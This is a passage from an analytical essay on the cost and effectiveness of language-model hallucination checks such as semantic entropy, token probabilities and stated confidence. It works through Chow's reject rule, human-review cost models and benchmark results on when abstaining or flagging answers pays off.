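The "fingerprint" in the title is weak. In a typical experiment, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed between right and wrong answers by at most about ten percentage points. The score also works less well when an answer has fewer than ten tokens, as many factual answers do.

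*Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) keeps the sampled answers but replaces the comparisons with a score based on the highest probabilities among those answers. It reports that this beats existing methods. At the invented prices, dropping the comparisons would save a large part of the cost of checking a short answer but almost none of the cost of checking a reasoning run.

### Asking for a number

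The simplest check is to ask the model how confident it is. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a version in which the model answers with a number from 0 to 100. If the request adds 20 tokens to the prompt and the answer takes three tokens, the check costs $0.00007 at the invented prices, compared with about $0.006 for ten samples and a cheap judge. It works with any model that returns text.

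The evidence for stated confidence is thin. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on short answers without reasoning. With Qwen3 1.7B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.577, compared with 0.650 for P(True), 0.699 for semantic entropy and 0.710 for perplexity.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters may be bad at rating its own answers. Stated confidence worked about 10% better in the larger model of each family than in the smaller one, and about 16% better in the Qwen models than in the Llama models. It may be far more useful on a leading model, but the larger models in this comparison had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, so a developer would have to test it before relying on it.

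Ou and colleagues also ranked the methods by their average performance on seven measures. A sampling method called Deg shared first place, and the probability of a single answer came next. Deg is one minus the average similarity between sampled answers. Suppose a pair of answers scores 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If ten answers split seven, two and one among three meanings, Deg is 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100, or 0.46, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement disagree. But on TriviaQA with the same small model, Deg's AUROC was 0.699, slightly below perplexity's.

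### When sampling is still worth its price

Drawing ten samples wastes money if an almost free score does as well, but on short factual questions the comparison depends on how well the researchers carried out the sampling method. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.703 for Llama 3 8B in the JPMorganChase tests and 0.851 for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B in tests by Phillips and colleagues. Some of the JPMorganChase results on TriviaQA are also based on only about 20 wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues showed that replacing the judge could turn a clear loss to token entropy on TriviaQA into a lead of 0.17.

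Sampling therefore probably improves detection on short factual questions, as long as the judge is good. It also takes the least compute on those questions. Token scores on them also pick up uncertainty about wording, which no calibration can fix.

On school maths problems, where solutions are long, token scores clearly beat semantic entropy with GPT-4o-mini, probably because two correct solutions can differ in their steps. A developer could compare only the final answers, but would still have to pay for every run. Developers have little reason to spend $3 on sampling before trying the token probabilities that come with the first answer.

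An example in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) is weak evidence that sampling small models with short answers reveals uncertainty that doesn't show up in their token probabilities. A model chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, then gave D, A, B, D and C in five samples. Both results can't come from the same distribution, because even if D had a probability of 99.9%, all five samples would be D more than 99% of the time. The program may have measured the entropy and drawn the samples under different settings.

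Consistent errors are not a good reason to choose either. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probabilities could in principle reveal an error that the model always repeats, if the model gives its own wording a low probability. But in tests by Tan's team, the average token probability did little better than guessing on such errors.

Access to token probabilities often determines which check a developer can use. If a provider returns only text, a developer can count meaning clusters or ask for a stated confidence, but can't compute token entropies. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes using an open model's token probabilities to estimate a closed model's uncertainty from one question and answer. If token probabilities are available, a developer can sample answers to a few hundred graded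 questions, compute both kinds of score from the same runs, and use sampling in production only if it clearly performs better.

The AUROCs below come from different models and questions, so only those from the same team are directly comparable. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, used here without the multiple-choice options.

| Method | Extra cost per question | Access and preparation | AUROC | Tested by |
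|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five to ten answers, plus comparisons | Text only, if it counts answers | TriviaQA 0.804, MMLU 0.663 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Correctness probe | Almost none | Activations and graded answers | TriviaQA 0.771, MMLU 0.679 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy probe | Almost none | Activations; sampled and clustered answers for training | TriviaQA 0.759, MMLU 0.628 | Phillips and colleagues |
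| Semantic self-distillation | Almost none | Activations; 128,000 sampled answers for training | TriviaQA 0.708, MMLU 0.623 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Almost none | Token probabilities; a reference set of answers | Median 0.653 over 80 tests | *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* |
| Perplexity | Almost none | Token probabilities | Median 0.652 over the same tests | *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* |
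| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only | TriviaQA 0.577, one small model | Ou and colleagues |

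## When a check is worth its price

Gal's claim in the University of Oxford's press release that computing semantic uncertainty is "a small price to pay" rests on four premises, not all of them stated:

1. A language model's answers are cheap.
2. Some errors are costly.
3. The check finds a useful share of the errors.
4. Someone can do something useful with a flagged answer.

How costly an error must be, and how good the check, follows from a decision rule that is much older than language models.

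### The rule for answering

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *L*, and saying nothing is worth 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than zero when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If an error does nine times as much harm, the system should be at least 90% sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used the same threshold and pointed out that the harm of an error depends on the context. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also showed that penalizing errors has the same effect as giving partial credit for abstaining. If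 "I don't know" receives 75% of a mark, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

Saying nothing can have a cost too. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, noted that a user who gets no answer still needs the information and may turn to customer support or another system. If a needless refusal costs *C*, answering is better when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than −*C*, which gives

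*p* > (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

Lei and colleagues set *C* to 2 in their main tests, which lowers the threshold a great deal for minor errors and very little for serious ones:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Threshold if refusing is free | Threshold if refusing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Always answer |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 99 | 99% | 97% |

Both thresholds are special cases of a rule that C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published in 1957 and developed further in 1970. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers. Chow was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. Such a machine can reject a smudged character instead of guessing. Chow gave a cost to each outcome, *w*_c for a correct reading, *w*_r for a rejection and *w*_m for a misreading, and proved that the average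 cost is lowest if the machine accepts the likeliest character only when its probability is at least

(*w*_m − *w*_r)/(*w*_m − *w*_c).

A gain is a negative cost, so a right answer worth 1 has *w*_c = −1. With *w*_r = *C* and *w*_m = *L*, the formula becomes (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). Chow's general method also allows different costs for different mistakes, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine.

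In the 1970 paper, Chow worked out how many errors each rejection removes. Suppose the machine rejects every character that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If its operator makes it slightly stricter, the next characters it rejects have about a 10% chance of being wrong, so ten more rejections remove about one error and nine correct readings. The stricter the machine gets, the more correct readings it rejects for each error it removes. Chow observed that removing the last few errors generally takes excessive rejection. A cautious system will therefore withhold many correct answers even if it estimates every probability perfectly.

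### The cost of the whole system

The rule covers one answer at a time. To compare whole systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, added up what a request costs on average:

*c*ᵢ + *q*ᵣ*c*ᵣ + *q*ₕ*c*ₕ + ∑ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ

Here *c*ᵢ is the cost of the first attempt, *q*ᵣ and *c*ᵣ are the probability and cost of a retry, and *q*ₕ and *c*ₕ are the probability and cost of human review. The last term adds up the cost *L*ₖ of each possible kind of failure, weighted by its probability *p*ₖ. A check on the answer raises the first term and usually the review term, so it is worth adding if it lowers the last term by more than that increase.

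Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A model gets 10% of its answers wrong. A check costs $0.05 per answer and flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. That is close to the 62% estimated earlier for an AUROC of 0.79 with the same share of false alarms. A person can review an answer for $5, which would pay for five minutes at $60 an hour, and never makes a mistake. The cost of the answers themselves is the same whatever the developer does, so it can be left out. If each error that gets through costs *E* dollars, 1,000 answers cost:

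| Policy | Checks | Reviews | Errors that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | $0 | $0 | 100 | 100*E* |
| Check, and review what the check flags | $50 | $1,200 | 40 | $1,250 + 40*E* |
| Review every answer | $0 | $5,000 | 0 | $5,000 |

The check flags 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so reviewers look at 240. Checking prevents 60 errors for $1,250, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $21. Reviewing every answer costs another $3,750 and prevents the remaining 40 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $94. Checking is therefore the cheapest policy when an error costs between about $21 and $94.

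Gal was right that computing is a small part of the price. It accounts for $50 of the $1,250, or 4%. Reviewing the wrong answers accounts for 24%, and reviewing right answers that the check flagged by mistake accounts for the other 72%. A developer who counts only computing would put the price at five cents an answer instead of $1.25.

Chow's rule gives nearly the same two figures, and the difference is the cost of the check. If a review costs $5, an answer is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is greater than 5/*E*, where *E* is the cost of an error in dollars. The flagged answers are wrong 25% of the time, so they are worth reviewing once an error costs more than $20. The unflagged ones are wrong 5.3% of the time, which raises the threshold to $95.

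### Changing the assumptions

The range in which checking is the cheapest policy moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Checking beats trusting above | Reviewing everything beats checking above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $21 | $94 |
| The check is free | $20 | $95 |
| The check flags 10% of right answers instead of 20% | $13 | $105 |
| The check flags 31% of wrong answers instead of 60% | $36 | $56 |
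| The model gets 2% wrong instead of 10% | $91 | $489 |

Making the check free hardly changes anything, while halving the false alarms lowers the first figure by more than a third. A developer should therefore be willing to pay more for a more accurate check. A token score costs less than sampling ten answers, but the saving matters little here if the score sends more correct answers to review.

The 31% in the table follows from the bell-curve assumption and an AUROC of 0.60, which is about what semantic entropy scored in *OpenHalDet*. A check that weak is still useful, but only in a narrow range, and one that flagged answers at random would never be the cheapest option. The premise that the check finds errors can therefore hold in one system and fail in another, depending on how well the developer has implemented the method and how many of the model's errors are consistent.

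A check is harder to justify when the model is more accurate. When only 2% of answers are wrong, the check still flags about a fifth of the correct ones, so reviewers spend almost all their time on false alarms, and each prevented error costs $91. If a better model's remaining errors are also more consistent, the check will catch fewer of them and the cost per prevented error will rise further.

The assumption that answers are cheap does not hold for long reasoning runs. If the check costs $3 per answer, about the price worked out earlier for such a run, checking costs $4,200 plus 40*E* in total and is never the cheapest policy, whatever the value of *E*. Trusting every answer is cheapest when an error costs less than $50, and reviewing every answer is cheapest when an error costs more. With the other assumptions unchanged, checking is not worthwhile if it costs more than $1.80 per answer.

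But a problem that takes a model 30,000 tokens of reasoning probably takes a person more than five minutes to review. If a review costs $50, running a $3 check is the cheapest policy when an error costs between $250 and $875. The value of a check depends on its cost relative to the review it might save, so $3 is worth paying to save an hour of a specialist's time.

*Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on fast uncertainty estimates for models that return only text, gives a similar example for financial advice. Senior review costs $50, junior review $20 and an automated response $0.50. Sending all 1,930 test questions to a senior reviewer would cost $96,500. Routing them by an uncertainty score lowers the cost to $60,244, but 27 wrong answers go out without review.

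The total excludes the cost of the 27 errors that get through. Routing saves $36,256, or about $1,340 per error. If the reviewers catch every error they see, routing is cheaper than full senior review only when the average error costs less than that, and a bad trade can easily cost an investor more.

### Refusing when nobody can review

Many systems have no reviewer, so they can only withhold flagged answers. In the example, 180 of the 240 flagged answers (75%) are right. By the answering rule, withholding them is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Of the 760 unflagged answers, 720 (94.7%) are right, so giving them is worthwhile only if an error does less than 18 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If errors are more harmful than that, the system should not answer at all unless the developer finds a better check.

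If the penalty for a refusal is twice the value of a right answer, as in *UtilityBench*, the two figures rise to 11 and 56. A refusal that sends someone to a customer support queue is therefore justified only if it prevents a fairly serious error.

A system that refuses almost everything can look efficient if its developer counts only the cost per correct answer. Abbas and colleagues compared a system that completes 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request with one that completes 90% at $0.10. The first costs $0.05 per correct answer and the second about $0.11. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the first yields a net benefit of $0.19 per request and the second $0.80. They preferred subtracting costs from benefits to using a ratio because subtraction ranks the systems sensibly.

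### Putting a price on errors

All these calculations need a value for *E*, and developers rarely have a good one. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated it for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

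With costs so close together, review is worthwhile only when an answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. On one of the two datasets, the models were right in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, so reviewing every answer would cost far more than it saved. Their cost formula overstates the value of review because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice, adding the full cost of each error the system misses and also subtracting that cost for each one it catches. Under that formula, review seems worthwhile once the chance of an error passes 32%.

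Bachar and colleagues counted what an error costs the business. A person who sees a violent video, or whose harmless post disappears, may be badly harmed without the business losing revenue. Abbas and colleagues warned that if *L*ₖ includes only refunds, fines and legal exposure, a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. They argued that *L*ₖ should include the damage to everyone affected, and that the operator should not set it alone, because low estimates make more systems look acceptable.

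They also argued that some harms should not be given a price. A severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data should instead have a maximum permitted probability, and only systems that stay below it should be compared on cost. In the worked example, the check lets through errors on 4% of all answers. If a third of those errors are severe, the severe error rate is about 1.3%, and the system fails a 1% limit whatever it costs. If the consistent errors described earlier keep the rate above the limit however tight the threshold is, the remaining options are to review every answer or not use the model for that task.

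Abbas and colleagues say the limit should also hold for each group of users separately, because the average error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for some groups, such as the Bengali speakers in the earlier example, is much higher.

Comparisons can help when some errors are plainly worse than others but money is the wrong unit for measuring the difference. For *UtilityBench*, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and had them choose the ones where a failure would have the greatest and least consequences. They used a statistical model to turn these choices into a score for the severity of a failure on each of 15,000 questions, and tested the results by having people judge a selection of the questions. The method shows which errors deserve a stricter threshold, but not how many dollars of reviewers' time a hospital should spend on them.

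### After the flag

The worked example assumes that a flag leads to a perfect correction. The simplest way to handle a flagged answer is to ask the same model again, but that may achieve nothing. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tested a model that decided which scientific papers to include in reviews of eight classes of drugs. On average, the model's first response was uncertain enough to trigger a second pass for 22% of the papers. The second prompt contained extra information, but the model confirmed its first decision every time. In the formula from *RADE*, these second passes added to the retry term without reducing the error term.

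A human reviewer can contribute something the model lacks, but not every error is easy to fix. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of choosing which answers to review when there is time for only a few. One ranks answers by the risk that they are wrong. The other ranks them by

risk × how easily a reviewer could correct the error × how much harm it would do ÷ the cost of reviewing it.

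The researchers tested both rankings on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They had planted errors in half of the answers, and reviewers had time to check 144. Both rankings filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but only about 43 of the errors selected by the risk ranking had a definite correction in the source documents, compared with about 102 for the other ranking. A reviewer can easily fix a wrong number if the table with the right one is at hand, but may notice that a claim overstates the scope of a finding without being able to tell what the claim should say.

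The share of flagged errors that reviewers can correct matters a great deal if the system still gives users the flagged answers that nobody can correct. Suppose reviewers in the worked example could correct only 30% of the flagged errors, about the same share as in the queue ranked by risk, and let the rest through. Checking would then prevent 18 errors instead of 60, and would beat trusting every answer only if an error cost more than about $69.

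If reviewers can also block an answer they can't correct, the two rankings are about equally good, since they find nearly the same number of errors. Park and colleagues gave no credit for blocking. Their preferred ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, including every claim with an overstated scope, because those were the hardest to correct. In medicine or law, blocking an answer is usually better than letting it through, so risk and harm should count more there than ease of correction.

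A developer can also state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to pass a question on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that stating the costs influenced models' decisions only when the models reasoned at length first. The developer therefore pays for that reasoning on every question, including the easy ones, so the method is more expensive than it seems.

### From a score to a probability

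Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, and semantic entropy doesn't provide it. At an entropy of 0.80 nats, for example, the most common answer may be right 90% of the time on one kind of question and 40% on another.

The usual remedy is calibration. The developer grades a set of answers, groups them by score, and uses the share of right answers in each group as the probability for new answers with similar scores. In a more elaborate version, Bachar and colleagues combined token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and its reports of missing evidence or unclear rules into a single score. They then converted the score into a probability and chose the threshold with the lowest total cost on answers they had set aside.

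Calibration needs more graded answers than one might expect. If a developer grades 100 unflagged answers and finds five wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If each review costs $5, the error cost at which reviewing unflagged answers becomes worthwhile could then be anywhere from $45 to $230. When errors are rarer, someone has to grade more answers to estimate the error rate equally well.

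*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and that separate thresholds for different classes can do better. For language models, this suggests using separate thresholds for drug doses and drug names if the same entropy corresponds to different chances of error in each.

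A developer only needs to know whether an answer's probability of being correct is above or below the threshold, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proposed training classifiers for that single yes-or-no decision because deep neural networks often estimate probabilities poorly. However, the developer has to retrain the classifiers whenever the costs change.

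Calibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. In the earlier example, nine of the 60 answers with zero entropy were wrong, so each of the 60 has a calibrated probability of 85% of being right. Under the answering rule, the system should give all of them if an error does less than about 5.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and none of them if it does more. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, found more generally that calibration alone can't correct a score that ranks answers wrongly. The developer then needs a different score, such as one from a probe trained on graded answers.

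### Other uses for the money

Even a check that saves more than it costs may be a poor choice if the same money would prevent more errors elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues likened the computation needed for semantic entropy to that needed for step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use a similar amount of computation for reasoning instead, which might make the answer right in the first place.

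Suppose a better model costs an extra $0.05 per answer, the same as the check, and gets 7% of answers wrong instead of 10%. (These numbers are invented too.) If the check flags the same shares of right and wrong answers for both models, 1,000 answers cost:

| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Original model, no check | 100*E* |
| Better model, no check | $50 + 70*E* |
| Original model with check and review | $1,250 + 40*E* |
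| Better model with check and review | $1,240 + 28*E* |

The better model is worth buying once an error costs more than $1.67, because it causes no false alarms. It is also worth buying before the check, because the better model with the check costs less than the original model with the check and lets through fewer errors. The original model with the check is therefore never the cheapest option. Adding the check to the better model is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $28. The objection that the money would do more elsewhere is therefore strong when errors are moderately costly, but when they are very costly, a developer should usually buy both the better model and the check.

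The calculation depends on the better model being better on the questions at hand, and sometimes a developer already uses the best one available. Abbas and colleagues noted that a cheap model with a good system for passing on difficult questions can beat an expensive model that answers everything.

Unlike resampling or voting, retrieving documents can correct an error that the model would repeat every time. Kalai and colleagues listed retrieval and tool use among the effective ways to reduce hallucinations. But retrieval can also introduce errors, because a document may be out of date or irrelevant, and Abbas and colleagues warned that an answer with citations can look better supported than it is. Retrieval is probably the better choice when the questions concern facts that a reliable source records. A check is more useful when no such source exists, or when the system has already consulted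 one and the model may still have misread it.

Majority voting, which returns the most common of several answers, adds little to the cost of a semantic entropy check because it can use the same samples. It is most useful where the right answer is the most common one but many runs miss it, as Nakkiran and colleagues found when base models reasoned through school maths problems. A vote would correctly answer many questions of this kind that semantic entropy would flag. It adds less on short factual questions, because the model's reply at a low temperature is usually the most common answer. A developer can do both by returning the majority answer and flagging the question if the majority is small.

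### What people do with a low score

A check can also do harm if people take the absence of a flag as proof that an answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that low semantic entropy lets a user be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error, and warned against relying on it too much. In the worked example, the check is useful, but 5.3% of unflagged answers are still wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

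How much harm this does depends on what users did before. Suppose that without a check, they notice half of the model's errors themselves, at no cost, so that 50 in every 1,000 answers do damage. If they stay just as careful with unflagged answers, the check lowers that number to 20 and is better than no check once an error costs more than about $42. If they stop looking for errors because the system seems to have done so already, all 40 unflagged errors do damage. The check then prevents only ten errors for its $1,250, or $125 each. As the cost of an error rises, reviewing every answer becomes worthwhile before the check does.

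No experiment described here measured how users of semantic entropy behave, so the size of the effect is unknown. But there is reason to expect some effect, because Abbas and colleagues cited research showing that both experts and novices rely too heavily on automated suggestions. Paid reviewers can have the same tendency and may approve a fluent answer even after the check has flagged it. If they miss one error in five, checking in the original example beats trusting every answer only when an error costs more than $26, instead of $21.

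The wording of the result may help. "The model gave the same answer ten times" is accurate and leaves room for doubt, while a green tick or the word "verified" suggests that someone has compared the answer with a source. A developer can also have reviewers check a small random sample of unflagged answers. In the example, reviewing 2% of them would add about $76 per 1,000 answers and show whether their error rate is still near 5%.

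## What checks achieve when errors are costly

The worked example above assumed a check that flags 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Kalai and colleagues measured a real check of about that quality on much stronger models than those in the semantic entropy tests. In February 2026 they gave 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA set to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

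### Two answers instead of one

In this check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. This is close to semantic entropy with two samples.

Kalai and colleagues published scores, not error rates. Each score is the share of right answers minus a penalty times the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the score at a penalty of 1 from the score at a penalty of 0 gives the share of wrong answers:

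| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and between 14% and 27% of the right ones. For Claude, it removed only a third of the wrong answers. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions without being asked to, far more than the others, so its remaining errors may have been mostly ones it repeats. That would fit the earlier suspicion that a model trained to decline when unsure still makes its consistent errors. But this is one model at its default settings, and its answers may vary less from run to run.

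Many errors got through the checks. Among the questions the system still answered, the error rate fell from 28% to 13% for Gemini and from 47% to 25% for GPT-5, but only from 45% to 37% for Claude.

The experiment cost $2,779 and produced about 173,000 answers, with four models each answering five versions of every question twice. That is roughly 1.6 cents per answer, including the comparisons. OATML's figure of "pennies per query" therefore holds for short factual questions, even with models that reason before they answer.

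Whether the check is worth using depends on the penalty. The scores at 3 and 9 below follow from the shares in the first table and are approximate. Each cell gives the score without the check, then with it:

| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
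| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

With no penalty for errors, the check lowers every score. It starts to raise scores once an error does about half as much harm as a right answer does good, or about a quarter as much for GPT-5. At a penalty of 9, though, every score is negative even with the check, so a system that always replied "I don't know" would do better than all four models. Comparing two answers is worth the money over a wide range of stakes, but it doesn't make these models safe to use where the stakes are high.

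### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The first column of that table shows plain accuracy, the measure most people use to compare models. A developer who tried the check on Gemini 3 Pro would see accuracy drop by ten points and might well discard the check, although it removed nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. That benchmark, WildBench, may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

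Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, two smaller OpenAI models differed in how often they declined to answer. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but when the prompt said that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and got 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

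Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model then knows whether it is sitting an exam where guessing is free or answering someone who would rather hear nothing than something false. With the rubric stated, the check improved the score of all four models at every penalty:

| Model | Stated penalty 0 | Stated penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
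| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Checking also helped at stated penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without it. The models were overconfident and answered too often, even though they had been told the penalty for an error.

The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a different check. The instructions at that penalty forbid abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The check no longer hurts accuracy there because it never withholds an answer.

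The tables also include results for telling the model about the penalty in the prompt. At a penalty of 1, this raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than the check achieved alone. For Claude, the two methods scored the same, at 0.14. The check did clearly better for Gemini and GPT-5, and combining the two methods did best for every model. Adding a sentence to the prompt costs almost nothing, so a developer should try it before paying for second answers.

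Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The developer would have to set the penalty for errors, which means deciding how bad an error is.

### Where the guesses come from

Better scoring would change how models behave when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues also show why they start out making things up, even if every sentence in their training text is true. The proof turns writing into sorting. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the model to sort them, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

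share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of statements missorted − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

|*V*| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny beside |*E*|. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off differs from their true share. Ordinary training keeps it small.

The factor of 2 arises because each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the sorting test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice as much. If the model gives valid statements too little probability, most of the missing probability goes to errors. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

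For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. As in the ecologists' reasoning, the share of things seen only once estimates how much remains unseen. Country capitals appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong.

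A third or more of the wrong answers passed the two-answer check. Resampling should catch almost all errors that are blind guesses among hundreds of options. For example, a model that guessed a birthday evenly across the year would give the same date twice only once in 365 tries. Most of the wrong answers that passed must therefore have come from a model that either favoured one wrong answer or was choosing among very few.

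### When some errors are worse than others

If every error carries the same penalty, a wrong film title counts as much as a wrong drug dose. UtilityBench, from Lei and colleagues, sets a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each of its 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets, including 500 medical exam questions and 1,000 legal questions. The other half can't be answered because they contain a false premise or lack information, so the model should decline them or ask for clarification.

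The prices come from the comparisons described earlier, for which language models had to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer. The fitted severity *η* of each question then becomes a cost:

*L*ᵢ = 2 × exp(*η*ᵢ − median *η*).

The median cost of an error is set to 2, a figure taken from research on money, where people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. The average is 5.1, and the range is 0.07 to 105. Twenty-five graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking correlated with the models' ranking at 0.71. This is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but it doesn't show that the costs are right in absolute terms, and clinicians or lawyers might have ranked the questions differently.

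A right answer or a proper refusal scores 1, an error loses *L*ᵢ, and a needless refusal loses 2. The benchmark combines these into one number by ranking a model's responses by a confidence score, replacing those below a cut-off with refusals, and averaging the total over every possible cut-off. It then rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. In the main comparison of 20 models, without extended reasoning, the confidence score only recorded whether the model had answered.

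| Model | Utility score | Right, answerable questions | Declined, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.82 | 62% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 72% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.78 | 70% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 75% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gets far more of the answerable questions right than Gemini 3.6 Flash but scores much lower. Lei and colleagues explain that Sol's readiness to answer raises its score in subjects where mistakes carry a small penalty and lowers it where the penalty is large.

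That explains part of the result, but the published rates suggest that the unanswerable questions matter more. On the answerable half, Sol got about 22% wrong and refused 3%, while Gemini got 16% wrong and refused 23%. If the penalty for a needless refusal is 2 and both models' mistakes are equally serious on average, Sol does better on this half unless the average penalty for a mistake is more than about 8. On the unanswerable half, Sol gave an answer 38% of the time and Gemini 8%. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the decision to make half the questions unanswerable. Few real services face such a mix, and a developer whose users mostly ask answerable questions might be better off with Sol.

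Reasoning at length also had mixed effects in the four models that Lei and colleagues tested with and without it. It raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points, but the models also declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. The utility score rose for one model, hardly changed for two and fell for the fourth.

They also tried better confidence scores. Agreement among five sampled answers, the measure in the study most similar to semantic entropy, changed the utility score of two small models by between −0.015 and +0.002. Token probabilities raised it by 0.01 to 0.07, and asking the models how confident they were raised it by 0.03 to 0.06. Resampling is probably a poor check for this mix of questions, because a model that accepts a false premise tends to accept it every time, so its answers agree. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary factual questions, where Kalai and colleagues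 found that comparing two answers helped a good deal.

Four models were also told to weigh the risk of each question before answering. For three of them, this worked less well than a plain hint that they could refuse. Models evidently respond better when told how serious an error would be than when they have to estimate it themselves.

### Promising a maximum error rate

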